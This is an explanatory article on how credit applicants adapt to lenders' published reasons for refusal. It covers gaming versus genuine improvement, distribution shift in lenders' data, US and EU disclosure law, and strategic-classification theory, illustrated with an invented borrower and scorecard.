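# How Borrowers Adapt to Published Lending Explanations, and What That Does to the Lender's Data

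## How explaining a credit decision can change later applicants

Credit scoring uses a statistical rule to estimate, from a person's records, how likely that person is to repay a loan. A lender that turns someone down often has to say why. US law, for example, requires it to give the main reasons. The applicant can then change what counted against them and apply again. But the lender's rule is based on the records of earlier borrowers. If many people act on what the lender told them, later applicants may look like the good borrowers in those records but not repay as reliably. Or they may have become good borrowers themselves. The lender finds out which only when it sees whether they repay, often a year or more later, and it uses the results in the next version of the rule.

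### Scorecards and thresholds

Most credit scores come from a scorecard, a table that gives points for each entry in a person's file. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how a model builder sets the points. The builder takes the credit records of a large sample of people at one date, then checks the same people 18 to 24 months later and sorts their accounts into "goods" and "bads". The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, lists payments 90 days or more overdue as a common sign of a bad account. The builder then uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to relate what was in the files at the first date to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The builder keeps the characteristics that predict best, typically eight to fifteen,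 divides each into ranges and converts the weights into points, which are added up to give a person's score.

To turn a credit score into a decision, a lender picks a threshold, or cut-off score, and grants credit only to applicants who score at or above it. Each lender chooses its own threshold, and a lower one brings more approvals but also more losses. Scores can separate risky borrowers from safe ones sharply. The Federal Reserve Board reproduced figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, showing that about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with fewer than 1 percent among those scoring 760 or more.

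Here is a small invented scorecard, with a threshold of 120.

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of card limits | half or more: 0; under half: 45 |
| Late payments in the last two years | two or more: 0; one: 25; none: 60 |
| Age of oldest account | under two years: 10; two to seven: 30; over seven: 50 |
| Credit applications in the last six months | three or more: 0; one or two: 15; none: 30 |

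### One borrower, once around the loop

Marta and the scorecard are both invented. She owes $4,600 on credit cards with combined limits of $5,000. She paid one bill late ten months ago, opened her first account four years ago and has not applied for credit recently. She now applies for a car loan. Her score is 0 + 25 + 30 + 30 = 85, and the lender refuses. In its letter, the lender gives two reasons: her balances are too high for her limits, and she has a recent late payment.

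Only time will remove the late payment, so she works on the balances. The letter does not mention that 45 points depend on getting them below half of her limits, which she would have known if the lender had published the whole table. Eight months later she owes $2,300 on the cards, 46 percent of her limits. She applies again, scores 130 and gets the loan.

The lender's data now include a new kind of record, that of a borrower whose balances are low but were high when she first applied. The lender won't know for a long time whether she repays. This gap between granting a loan and knowing its result is called the label delay. If the lender waits the usual 18 to 24 months to call an account good or bad and refits its scorecard every couple of years, which the Federal Reserve Board describes as typical, her loan won't affect anyone's points for between one and a half and four years. Until then,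 the lender uses the old points table for every applicant who follows the same advice.

One borrower acting on an explanation does not change a lender's scorecard, but many borrowers doing so can. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many rejected applicants act on recourse, meaning advice on what to change in order to be accepted later. In the paper's setup, a share α of the lender's data describes people before any advice, and the remaining 1 − α describes rejected applicants after they acted on it. The lender fits a new model to this mixture but keeps its old threshold, so an applicant who did everything the first model required can still be rejected by the second.

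Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, write that the usual industry defence against manipulation is to keep the decision rule secret and retrain it whenever it starts to fail. They object that a lender working this way discovers manipulation by making bad loans. They report that in digital credit, where companies grant small loans by phone based on phone-use data, borrowers have learned which behaviours raise their limits and several lenders have cut back lending as a result.

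### Gaming and improvement

How Marta lowered her balances matters more than the fact that she did. Suppose she worked extra shifts and paid off $2,300. She now owes half as much, pays less interest and has more left each month for the car loan. This is improvement, a change in her circumstances that makes her more likely to repay. Suppose instead that she paid the $2,300 with money borrowed from her brother, who doesn't report to a credit bureau. She still owes $4,600, but the lender can look up only half of it. This is gaming, which changes the model's input data without changing her chance of repaying.

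Many actions fall between improving only the score and improving the borrower's ability to repay. If Marta's brother charges no interest, her monthly burden is a little lighter, so his loan helps her repay as well as raising her score. If she paid down the cards with all her savings, her debt is smaller, but the next car repair may leave her unable to make her payments.

Products are sold for both genuine improvement and gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a modelling study that takes its cases from consumer credit, counts on-time repayment and credit-builder loans as improvement and tradeline renting as manipulation. A credit-builder loan is a small loan whose proceeds the lender usually holds back until the borrower has paid it off. Renting a tradeline means paying to be added to a stranger's long-standing, well-kept account so that its history appears in one's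 own credit file. Tradeline renting is clearly manipulation, but credit-builder loans are harder to classify. A careful person with an empty file may take one only to have something on record. Because her chance of repaying was already high, the loan is gaming under a strict reading of the definition, even though it makes her file more accurate.

Early research on how people adapt to scoring rules treated all adaptation as gaming to be suppressed. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that in loan approvals and school admissions, decision-makers should want some adaptation. The difference depends on whether people change a causal feature, which changes the outcome itself, or a proxy, which changes only the prediction.

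Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made this exact. They compare the outcome Y that people would have after responding to a rule f with the outcome they would have had otherwise, and average over the population:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

Miller and colleagues say that the rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative. The first term is a counterfactual, which a lender cannot estimate from past loans alone. People with low card balances repay more often, but the low balances may not be the reason. The Federal Reserve Board observes that high balances may reflect a loss of income or an inability to manage debt. To the extent that job loss causes defaults, lowering a balance does not address the cause. Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage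 improvement requires solving a causal problem of this sort.

A lender cannot necessarily avoid gaming by looking up which features are causal and using only those. Miller and colleagues also construct a case in which the rule uses only a symptom, yet people improve because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. A record of punctual payment is somewhat similar. It may be only a sign of sound finances, but for most people the easiest way to get one is to have the money ready each month.

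### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a lender trained its model on and the data it now uses the model on. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features repay as often as before. Concept shift is a change in how often people with the same features repay.

This example shows how borrowers' actions lead to one or the other. It starts with 2,000 applicants who are alike on paper except for their card balances. Half have high balances, and 20 percent of them default. The other half have low balances, and 5 percent of them default. After the lender publishes an explanation, 400 typical members of the high-balance group reduce their balances, which brings the low-balance group to 1,400. The last column assumes that the lender later sees whether each applicant repaid, refits its scoring model on these applicants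 alone, and scales points to the log-odds of repayment.

| What the 400 did | Their default rate afterwards | Default rate of the whole low-balance group | Points for low balances after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 20% | 9.3% | 26 |
| Partial improvement | 12% | 7.0% | 35 |
| Full improvement | 5% | 5.0% | 45 |

In every row, the share of applicants with low balances has risen from half to seven in ten. With full improvement, that is the only change, so this is covariate shift alone. A low balance is as good a sign as before, and the old points still apply. With gaming, a low balance is a worse sign than before, so there is concept shift as well as covariate shift. A later applicant with Marta's first file who followed the same advice would reach 85 + 26 = 111 points, which is below the threshold. People who always kept low balances also lose 19 points, even though their behavior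 hasn't changed.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) prove the general version in *Causal Strategic Classification*. When a rule relies on features that do not cause the outcome, people's responses can change both the mix of features (covariate shift) and how those features relate to the outcome (concept shift). When it relies only on causal features, the responses produce only covariate shift, provided that the causes missing from the file are independent of the causes in it. That condition is hard to meet in credit. People with high balances may more often have unsteady jobs, and paying down a card does not make a job steadier, so their risk falls, but not to the level of people whose balances were already low. This case is the middle row of the table, and it is why concept shift alone does not prove that anyone gamed the rule.

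Gaming causes concept shift, a change in repayment among people with the same file, because it gives riskier applicants files that used to belong to safer ones. König and colleagues reverse this when they summarise Horowitz and Rosenfeld, writing that gaming affects only the mix of features and that improvement is what alters repayment given the features. The mistake is easy to make because gaming leaves each person's own repayment unchanged.

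The arithmetic also assumed that the lender knew every applicant's outcome. Lenders see repayment only for the people they lend to, a problem called selective labels. The lender would refuse many of the 600 applicants still carrying high balances and never learn how they would have done. Because lending to refused applicants just to find out would cost too much, model builders make assumptions about how they would have performed, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing.

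### Drift with other causes

Scorecards become less accurate even when borrowers don't adapt to explanations. The FDIC tells its examiners to expect cut-off scores and models to predict less well over time because of economic changes, demographic shifts and entry into new markets. It does not list borrowers' responses to explanations as a reason. A recession makes people with unchanged files default more often, which is concept shift. A new card for students brings in applicants with short credit histories, which is covariate shift.

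So the type of shift does not reveal the cause. Unlike outside causes, the loop should change the features that the explanations name, among people who had a reason to respond, and after the explanations went out. There is no particular reason to expect a recession to push people to just under half of their card limits. Research on advice to rejected applicants has mostly looked at the outside causes. König and colleagues list earlier studies of how such advice fares when the data change through corrections, the passage of time or a move to another region, and object that this work leaves out the change that the advice itself causes.

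### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The worry predates machine learning and comes from monetary policy. In July 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave papers at a conference in Sydney, including one on Britain's experience of monetary management, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published them the next year. A remark of his from that time became Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restates it as the claim that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

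In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised how economists of the day predicted the effects of a new policy. They fitted equations to past data and assumed the fitted numbers would stay the same under the new policy. Lucas argued that those numbers reflect decisions people made under the old policy, so a new policy changes the decisions and the numbers with them. His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. It can look stable for years, but a government that tries to exploit it with permanently higher inflation gets no lasting drop in unemployment, because people come to expect the inflation.

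The points in a scorecard are fitted numbers of the same kind. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) applies the argument to lending. A lender estimates the link between a feature and repayment from borrowers who had no reason to distort the feature, then announces the result to borrowers who can inflate the feature at a cost. When the lender re-estimates, the baseline, the weight on the feature, or both fall, unless the feature never predicted repayment, in which case it earns no points and borrowers have no reason to inflate it. Hennessy and Goodhart calculate the error for a lender that keeps using the old weights. In their simplest case, where the cost of distorting a feature rises with the square of the distortion, the lender overrates every applicant by the sum of the squared weights divided by a cost parameter. The error is therefore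 larger when the lender puts heavier weights on features that are easy to distort.

Both papers assume that borrowers can only game their scores, so neither shows how much of the response is real improvement. Neither measures how much less informative actual credit scores have become, though Gamba and Hennesy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, as worrying that scores may no longer mean what they did because people work so hard to raise them.

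Lucas saw these warnings more as a reason to make rules public than to keep them secret. People learn of unannounced policy changes slowly and unevenly, and nobody can forecast their response. There is some hope of forecasting it from past data if the change is a rule that everyone has discussed and understood. Policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence."

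## What applicants are told, and the objection that they will game it

Few lenders tell applicants as much as Lucas wanted policy makers to tell citizens. Most tell rejected applicants only briefly what counted against them, and US law requires little more. European law now requires more, and lenders and credit bureaus object that people will use the information to game their scores.

### One refusal in five forms

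The table shows five ways of telling Marta that she was refused with a score of 85 against a threshold of 120, ordered roughly from the one that gives her the least to act on to the one that gives her the most. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in her data that would have reversed the decision. A score simulator is an online tool that lets her enter hypothetical changes and see the resulting score.

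| Form | What Marta reads | What she still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | "Card balances relative to limits. Late payments." | How much each one counted and how far she fell short |
| Key score factors | "Your score is 85, on a scale from 10 to 185. It was lowered mainly by card balances and late payments." | The threshold, and how many points a change would bring |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved you if your card balances had been below $2,500." | Whether some other change would have worked too |
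| Score simulator | "Balances of $2,300: 130 points. A new card with a $5,000 limit: 115 points." | The threshold, and the effect of anything she doesn't think of trying |
| Full formula | The whole points table and the threshold of 120 | Whether the table will be the same when she applies again |

The new card in the simulator would double Marta's limits to $10,000, so the $4,600 she owes would fall to 46 percent of them and earn her 45 points. Applying for the card would lose her 15 points, but the application would no longer count after six months. She would then have 130 points and get the car loan without paying off any of her debt. She might have guessed this from the principal reasons, but the simulator lets her check it and plan the timing.

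A simulator can also reveal the formula. Marta's scorecard has eleven entries. Someone who knew the ranges could work out every possible score with eight queries, one for a starting file and one for each of the seven entries that file doesn't use.

The order of the table is only rough. Marta, acting alone, may find the counterfactual explanation more useful than the formula, because she can see what to do without any arithmetic. The formula is more useful to a company that advises thousands of applicants and can work out the easiest route to approval for each.

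### United States: reasons without directions

Two federal laws govern what an American lender must tell someone it refuses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must announce its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives its specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The agency requires no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence"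 instead of "too short a period of residence."

The CFPB accepts several methods for identifying the principal reasons from a scorecard. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the threshold. In another, it compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as these invented averages for Marta's scorecard show.

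| Characteristic | Marta's points | Average just above the threshold | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 0 | 30 | 22 |
| Late payments | 25 | 45 | 48 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 25 | 33 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 22 | 21 |

Compared with people just above the threshold, Marta loses 30 points for her balances and 20 for late payments. Compared with all applicants, she loses 23 points for late payments, 22 for her balances, and a small number for the age of her oldest account. If applicants work on whatever the lender lists first, she will pay down her cards under the first comparison but wait for a late payment to expire under the second.

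The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures when the lender used an outside credit report or score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists what the applicant must then receive, including the score, the date it was created, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The lender may list up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may be only part of the lender's decision, and the CFPB warns that they do not replace the principal reasons for that decision.

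Lawmakers wanted these notices partly to prevent discrimination. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes them as a way to make lending decisions transparent and protect applicants from bias. The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments to the Act also hoped that rejected applicants would learn where their credit was deficient. Congress therefore expected borrowers to adapt and saw this as a benefit.

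The rules on notices have changed less in recent years than the CFPB's guidance on them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the notice requirement to decisions made with complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately describe the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation behind them remains, and its appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, still bars a lender from simply ticking the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

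Two rules from 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B. As CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises them, the April rule removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The May rule, on small-business lending, dropped the requirement that lenders report reasons for denial to the government. It does not change notices to applicants, but it removes data that could have shown which reasons lenders give and how those reasons change over time.

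Some states are going further. From 1 January 2027, a bank in Colorado that uses AI to deny a loan must show the customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing the data helps customers find mistakes, but it does not show how many points each entry earns.

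### European Union: how different data would have changed the score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions of any kind that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Credit bureaus used to argue that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), says the ruling considerably strengthened consumers' rights. The German law firm Heuking (2026) notes that it also called Germany's existing law on scoring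 into question. SCHUFA has since published the points table for its new score.

Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what counts as meaningful information. Langenbucher and Bauer recount the facts in *Explaining credit scores* (2025). An Austrian woman wanted to extend a mobile phone contract at €10 a month, and the phone company refused because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked the bureau for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness. She went to court to find out what the phone company had received. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the bureau to disclose her data, the formula, the value of each input and the intervals within which a value would have stayed the same. The expert also wanted a list of other people the bureau had scored by the same rules.

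The Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not follow it. A bureau could instead show Marta how much her score would have changed if her data had been different. She would then learn how many points lower balances would have added, which an American lender does not have to tell her.

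Langenbucher and Bauer see a weakness in this solution. A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, and only the company can generate them, so it can choose those that make it look best. Marta, for example, would have been approved with lower balances, which would have brought her to 130 points, or with a clean payment record, which would have brought her to exactly 120. A lender could truthfully give her either explanation, but she can only act on the first, because she can't undo a missed bill. Langenbucher and Bauer would give a neutral body access to the model and have it produce standard explanations.

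For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) adds rights against the lender. Germany published its version in the federal law gazette on 18 May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the borrower can ask for a person to explain the assessment and its logic, hear the borrower's side and review the decision. A lender that refuses a loan because of a bureau's report must promptly disclose what the report contained, which database it came from and which categories of data the lender considered.

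The same German law contains section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which vzbv dates to November 2026. On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the personal data and criteria used, the relative weights of the most influential criteria, how informative the score is and who received it. This is more detail than a list of key factors but less than a points table. The law also bans certain inputs, including a person's age, sex, name and address, data from social networks, and payments into and out of bank accounts. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to calculating the probability. A feature can meet this requirement by predicting repayment, even if it doesn't cause it.

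Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one. Credit assessment is on the high-risk list, but the date the right takes effect is open to dispute. Mondaq reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved many of the obligations for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same later date for high-risk systems in fields such as access to essential services. However, the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement as limited to individual obligations and certain categories of system. Article 86 is outside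 the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements, which supports the earlier date, but it depends on the high-risk list, which supports the later one. A lender is therefore likely to object if an applicant invokes the right before December 2027.

### Secrecy as a defence against gaming

Companies defend secrecy on two grounds. The first is that a scoring formula is valuable property, as Dun & Bradstreet argued in the Austrian case. The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but not that they justify refusing all information. It endorsed having the bureau show the material to a court, which would decide what to pass on. Langenbucher and Bauer add that an explanation of one person's score typically does not let anyone reconstruct the whole model. That is plausible for a complex model and a single letter, but less plausible when the model is a small scorecard with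 a simulator, or when a company collects thousands of letters.

The other ground is gaming, which can cost points even for applicants who did nothing, as in the earlier card-balance example.

Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky developed this argument in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), with credit scoring as one of their main examples. They object that most debate about algorithms overlooks how people respond to a rule and how its designers respond in turn. A lender might keep the rule secret, change it often or switch to features that are hard to alter. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that these moves and countermoves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. If Marta's lender gave more weight to the age of the oldest account, which applicants can't easily change, gaming would be harder, but a careful 20-year-old would have no way to earn the points.

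In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that the logic of scoring systems should be open to public inspection and that people whose lives depend on scores should have procedural safeguards. They saw little evidence that losing secrecy would hold back innovation. They also proposed letting people see how hypothetical changes to their credit histories would affect their scores, which is what a simulator does. Their argument is mainly about fairness to the person scored. It does not show that gaming would be rare, and a simulator is among the forms of explanation that help a gamer most.

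In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that people can game a decision rule only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about it. Whether they can depends on how closely the features it uses are tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether changing them leads to wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about gaming are overblown and that useful disclosure is often possible.

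Their criteria separate the four rows of Marta's scorecard quite well. A record of paying on time is closely tied to repayment and hard to fake, so the lender risks little by explaining it. Applicants can make their oldest account older only by waiting or by renting a place on a stranger's account. Holding off on applications for six months is easy and may be a weak sign of whether a person will repay. Card balances are the difficult case, because Marta can lower them with or without improving her chance of repaying.

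So the gaming objection is stronger against publishing the exact point at which balances start to earn 45 points than against telling Marta that balances matter. But a lender can't fully apply these criteria using its old loan records, because of the causal problem that Miller and colleagues identified. The law articles use examples and do not measure how much gaming disclosure causes. Researchers have since tried to measure this in experiments. Secrecy is also an unreliable defence, as the digital lenders described by Björkegren and colleagues found.

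German consumer advocates agree that explanations can lead to gaming, but they would deal with it by changing the score. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), the consumer federation vzbv warns that if a score uses features with no direct link to payment, explaining it will lead people to change those features and nothing else. If frequent moves lower a score, for example, people have a reason to stay put, but doing so doesn't make them pay their bills more punctually. The federation therefore wanted such features banned, and section 37a now excludes address data. It also wanted bank transactions excluded to protect privacy, and the law does that too. Excluding transactions may make gaming harder to detect, since a bank statement would show the $2,300 from Marta's brother.

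### What a counterfactual explanation assumes

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan question whether these explanations tell people what to do. Counterfactual explanations and American principal reasons both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that this is useful only under assumptions that often fail, one of which is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world.

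"Balances below $2,500" describes a state of Marta's file that she could reach with extra shifts, her savings or her brother's money, and the lender's model scores all three the same. An action can also change several features at once. If a lender tells someone to raise their income, they may take a better-paid job and lose points for having just started it. Sometimes the natural response to a reason makes things worse. The CFPB requires a lender to disclose "age of automobile" if it was a real reason for refusal, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. An applicant who chooses a newer car in response may need to borrow more.

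Another problem is that to choose the "smallest" change, the lender has to compare unlike things, such as $2,100 less debt and one fewer late payment. Developers often compare them by how much each feature varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues object that this distribution cannot show how hard a change is for a particular person. Marta took eight months to pay off $2,100, which someone with savings could do in a minute.

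They also point out that features matter outside the credit decision. Marta could sell her old car to pay down her cards, and then have no way to get to work. Many explanations also assume that the model is stable, that increasing a favorable feature always helps, and that the outcome is a simple yes or no. But a lender may approve Marta at a high interest rate, and the model may change while she follows the advice, as in the earlier gaming example.

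A lender could give Marta better advice if it knew more about her job, family and savings. But Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, since the lender would have to pry into her life to give an explanation meant to respect her autonomy. They also see a conflict between giving useful explanations and keeping the model secret, because the more fully a lender explains which changes would help, the more of the model it reveals. To avoid rewarding gaming, the lender could try naming an action, such as paying off $2,100 from income, instead of a target for her balances. But unless it checks where the money came from, its scorecard will still give her the 45 points if she uses her brother's money.

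## Theory: how borrowers respond to a rule they know

A lender that expects applicants to act on its explanations can allow for this when it sets its rule. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In their models, a lender announces a rule and applicants respond to it, so the lender looks for the rule that will work best after they respond.

### The lender moves first

Most of this work starts from a game that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) described in *Strategic Classification*. The lender commits to a rule f, which gives 1 for an applicant it accepts and 0 for one it refuses. Applicants see the rule, and each can change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If a loan is worth β to an applicant, the applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

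β f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Applicants change nothing if the lender would accept them anyway; otherwise they make the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, as long as it costs less than β. Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender knows these costs and that changing features does not affect applicants' chance of repaying, so every response is gaming. The lender therefore tries to accept the people it would have accepted on their original features.

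Suppose a lender uses a score that runs from 300 to 850 and wants to accept everyone whose original score is at least 650. Getting the loan is worth €200 to each applicant, and each extra point on the score costs €5. An applicant will then pay for up to 40 points, so if the lender publishes a threshold of 650, everyone from 610 up can reach it. The lender foresees this and moves the threshold to

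650 + 200/5 = 690.

Someone who starts at 650 can just afford to reach 690, and someone who starts at 649 can't. The lender again accepts exactly the people it wanted. But an honest applicant at 660, who was good enough all along, must now spend €150 to get a loan that is worth €200 to her. (This assumes that people go ahead when the cost exactly equals the gain. Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, which would place the threshold a hair below 690.)

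Real scores combine several features, some cheaper to change than others. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each feature has a fixed price per unit, applicants put all their money into the feature that gives the most points per euro. The lender must raise its threshold by β times that feature's points per euro. If applicants could get points at €2 each by renting a place on a stranger's account, they could gain 100 points instead of 40, and the threshold would have to rise to 750. The applicant at 660 who sticks to honest methods at €5 a point would then need €450, so she would give up. One feature that is cheap to game can therefore shut out people who would never game it, unless the lender gives that feature less weight.

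Hardt and colleagues also solve the lender's problem for many features at once when costs are what they call separable. In the simplest version, every possible file has a cost, and moving from one file to another costs the applicant the difference, or nothing if the new file's cost is lower. The lender can then learn from a manageable number of past records a rule that is almost as accurate as any rule could be once applicants respond. This rule accepts everyone whose file has a cost above a certain threshold.

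That assumption is hard to believe for credit files. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that it makes moving between any two files free in at least one direction. If one applicant has low card balances and two late payments, and another has high balances and a clean record, one of them must be able to acquire the other's file at no cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They tested their own method on spam from a Brazilian social network, with costs designed to reflect a spammer's lost revenue. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

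### Who pays for the higher threshold

Moving the threshold to 690 restores the lender's accuracy at its good customers' expense. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this expense the social burden and define it as the average cost of getting accepted among people who would repay:

B(f) = E[cheapest change that gets a person accepted | the person would repay].

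Four hypothetical applicants, all of whom would repay, have original scores of 630, 660, 680 and 720. The table shows what happens to them at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Lowest original score that leads to a loan | Cost to the applicant at 660 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 610 | €0 | €25 |
| 670 | 630 | €50 | €62.50 |
| 690 | 650 | €150 | €125 |

The last figure includes the €300 that the applicant at 630 would have to spend to reach 690. She wouldn't spend it, because the loan is worth only €200 to her, but the definition includes the cost of acceptance whether or not the person pays it.

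Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the original threshold comes with a higher social burden. The most accurate threshold, here 690, has the highest burden of any the lender would sensibly consider, since a higher one would add burden and reduce accuracy. They suggest that lenders choose a threshold between the original and the most accurate one, or start at the original and raise it slowly as applicants learn the rule. The proof requires that moving to a file with a higher probability of repayment always takes effort or money, that moving to a worse one takes neither, and that these moves do not change whether people repay.

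One reason the burden can fall more heavily on one group than on another is that the group's good borrowers may start with lower scores. In 301,536 credit scores from the bureau TransUnion, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They calculated that a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between the two groups. The calculation uses real scores and repayments, but the cost of raising a score by a point is an assumption, for which they tried several values.

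The other reason is that changing a score may cost one group more. A second group might have the same four scores but pay €10 a point, perhaps because its members earn less or have less time. Its burden would then be €50 at the original threshold and €250 at 690, and the gap between the groups would grow from €25 to €125.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a lender that applies one rule to both groups, as it must if the law forbids separate rules by race or sex. At €5 a point, people can gain 40 points, so the right threshold for the first group is 690. At €10 a point, they can gain only 20, so the right threshold for the second group is 670. Suppose the lender settles on 680. People in the first group who started between 640 and 649 then get loans they shouldn't, while people in the second who started between 650 and 659 are wrongly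 refused. Hu and colleagues prove that, at any threshold worth choosing, the lender errs only in favour of the group with low costs and only against the group with high costs. Their proof assumes that the lender knows both groups' costs exactly, so better information would not remove the errors. For rules with several features, it also assumes that costs are linear.

A subsidy meant to help the second group with its costs can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the lender had settled on 670 and now pays half of the second group's expenses. Everyone then pays €5 a point, and the lender can raise its standard to 690 without making any mistakes. An applicant from the second group who starts at 660 used to pay €100 for ten points. She now pays €150 for thirty, even with the subsidy. Hu and colleagues prove that in some cases the subsidy that is best for the lender leaves no applicant in either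 group better off and makes some in both worse off. They add that a lender can avoid this by keeping its standard unchanged when it introduces the subsidy.

### When the response changes repayment

All of these results assume that applicants' spending is wasted. If the €150 went toward paying down debt, the applicant might become more likely to repay, and a demanding rule could do some good.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies how a rule can reward useful effort when the person who sets it sees only the features. Its example is a teacher who wants students to study rather than cheat. The same reasoning works for credit. Suppose an hour of extra paid work adds 2 points to a borrower's balance feature and 2 to her payment record. An hour spent moving debt where no credit bureau can see it adds 3 points to the balance feature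 alone. An hour spent disputing late payments that really happened adds 3 points to the payment record alone.

If the lender scores only balances, an hour of hiding debt raises a borrower's score more than an hour of work. If it weights both features equally, an hour of work adds 4 points and an hour of either trick adds 3, so a borrower who wants a high score will work. The lender can therefore reward honest effort even though there is a faster way to improve each feature separately. But if each trick added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would improve both features as much as an hour of work and leave 12 minutes over, so no choice of weights could make work the better option.

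Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum of the features is enough to reward the desired effort unless borrowers can swap that effort for something quicker. If they can, no rule that gives higher scores for higher feature values will work, however complicated. This gives a lender a reason to keep a feature that people can game if honest effort improves it and other features at the same time. The result assumes that the lender knows how every kind of effort affects every feature and which kinds it wants to encourage. It also assumes that borrowers have a fixed amount of effort and divide it in the way that most raises their score.

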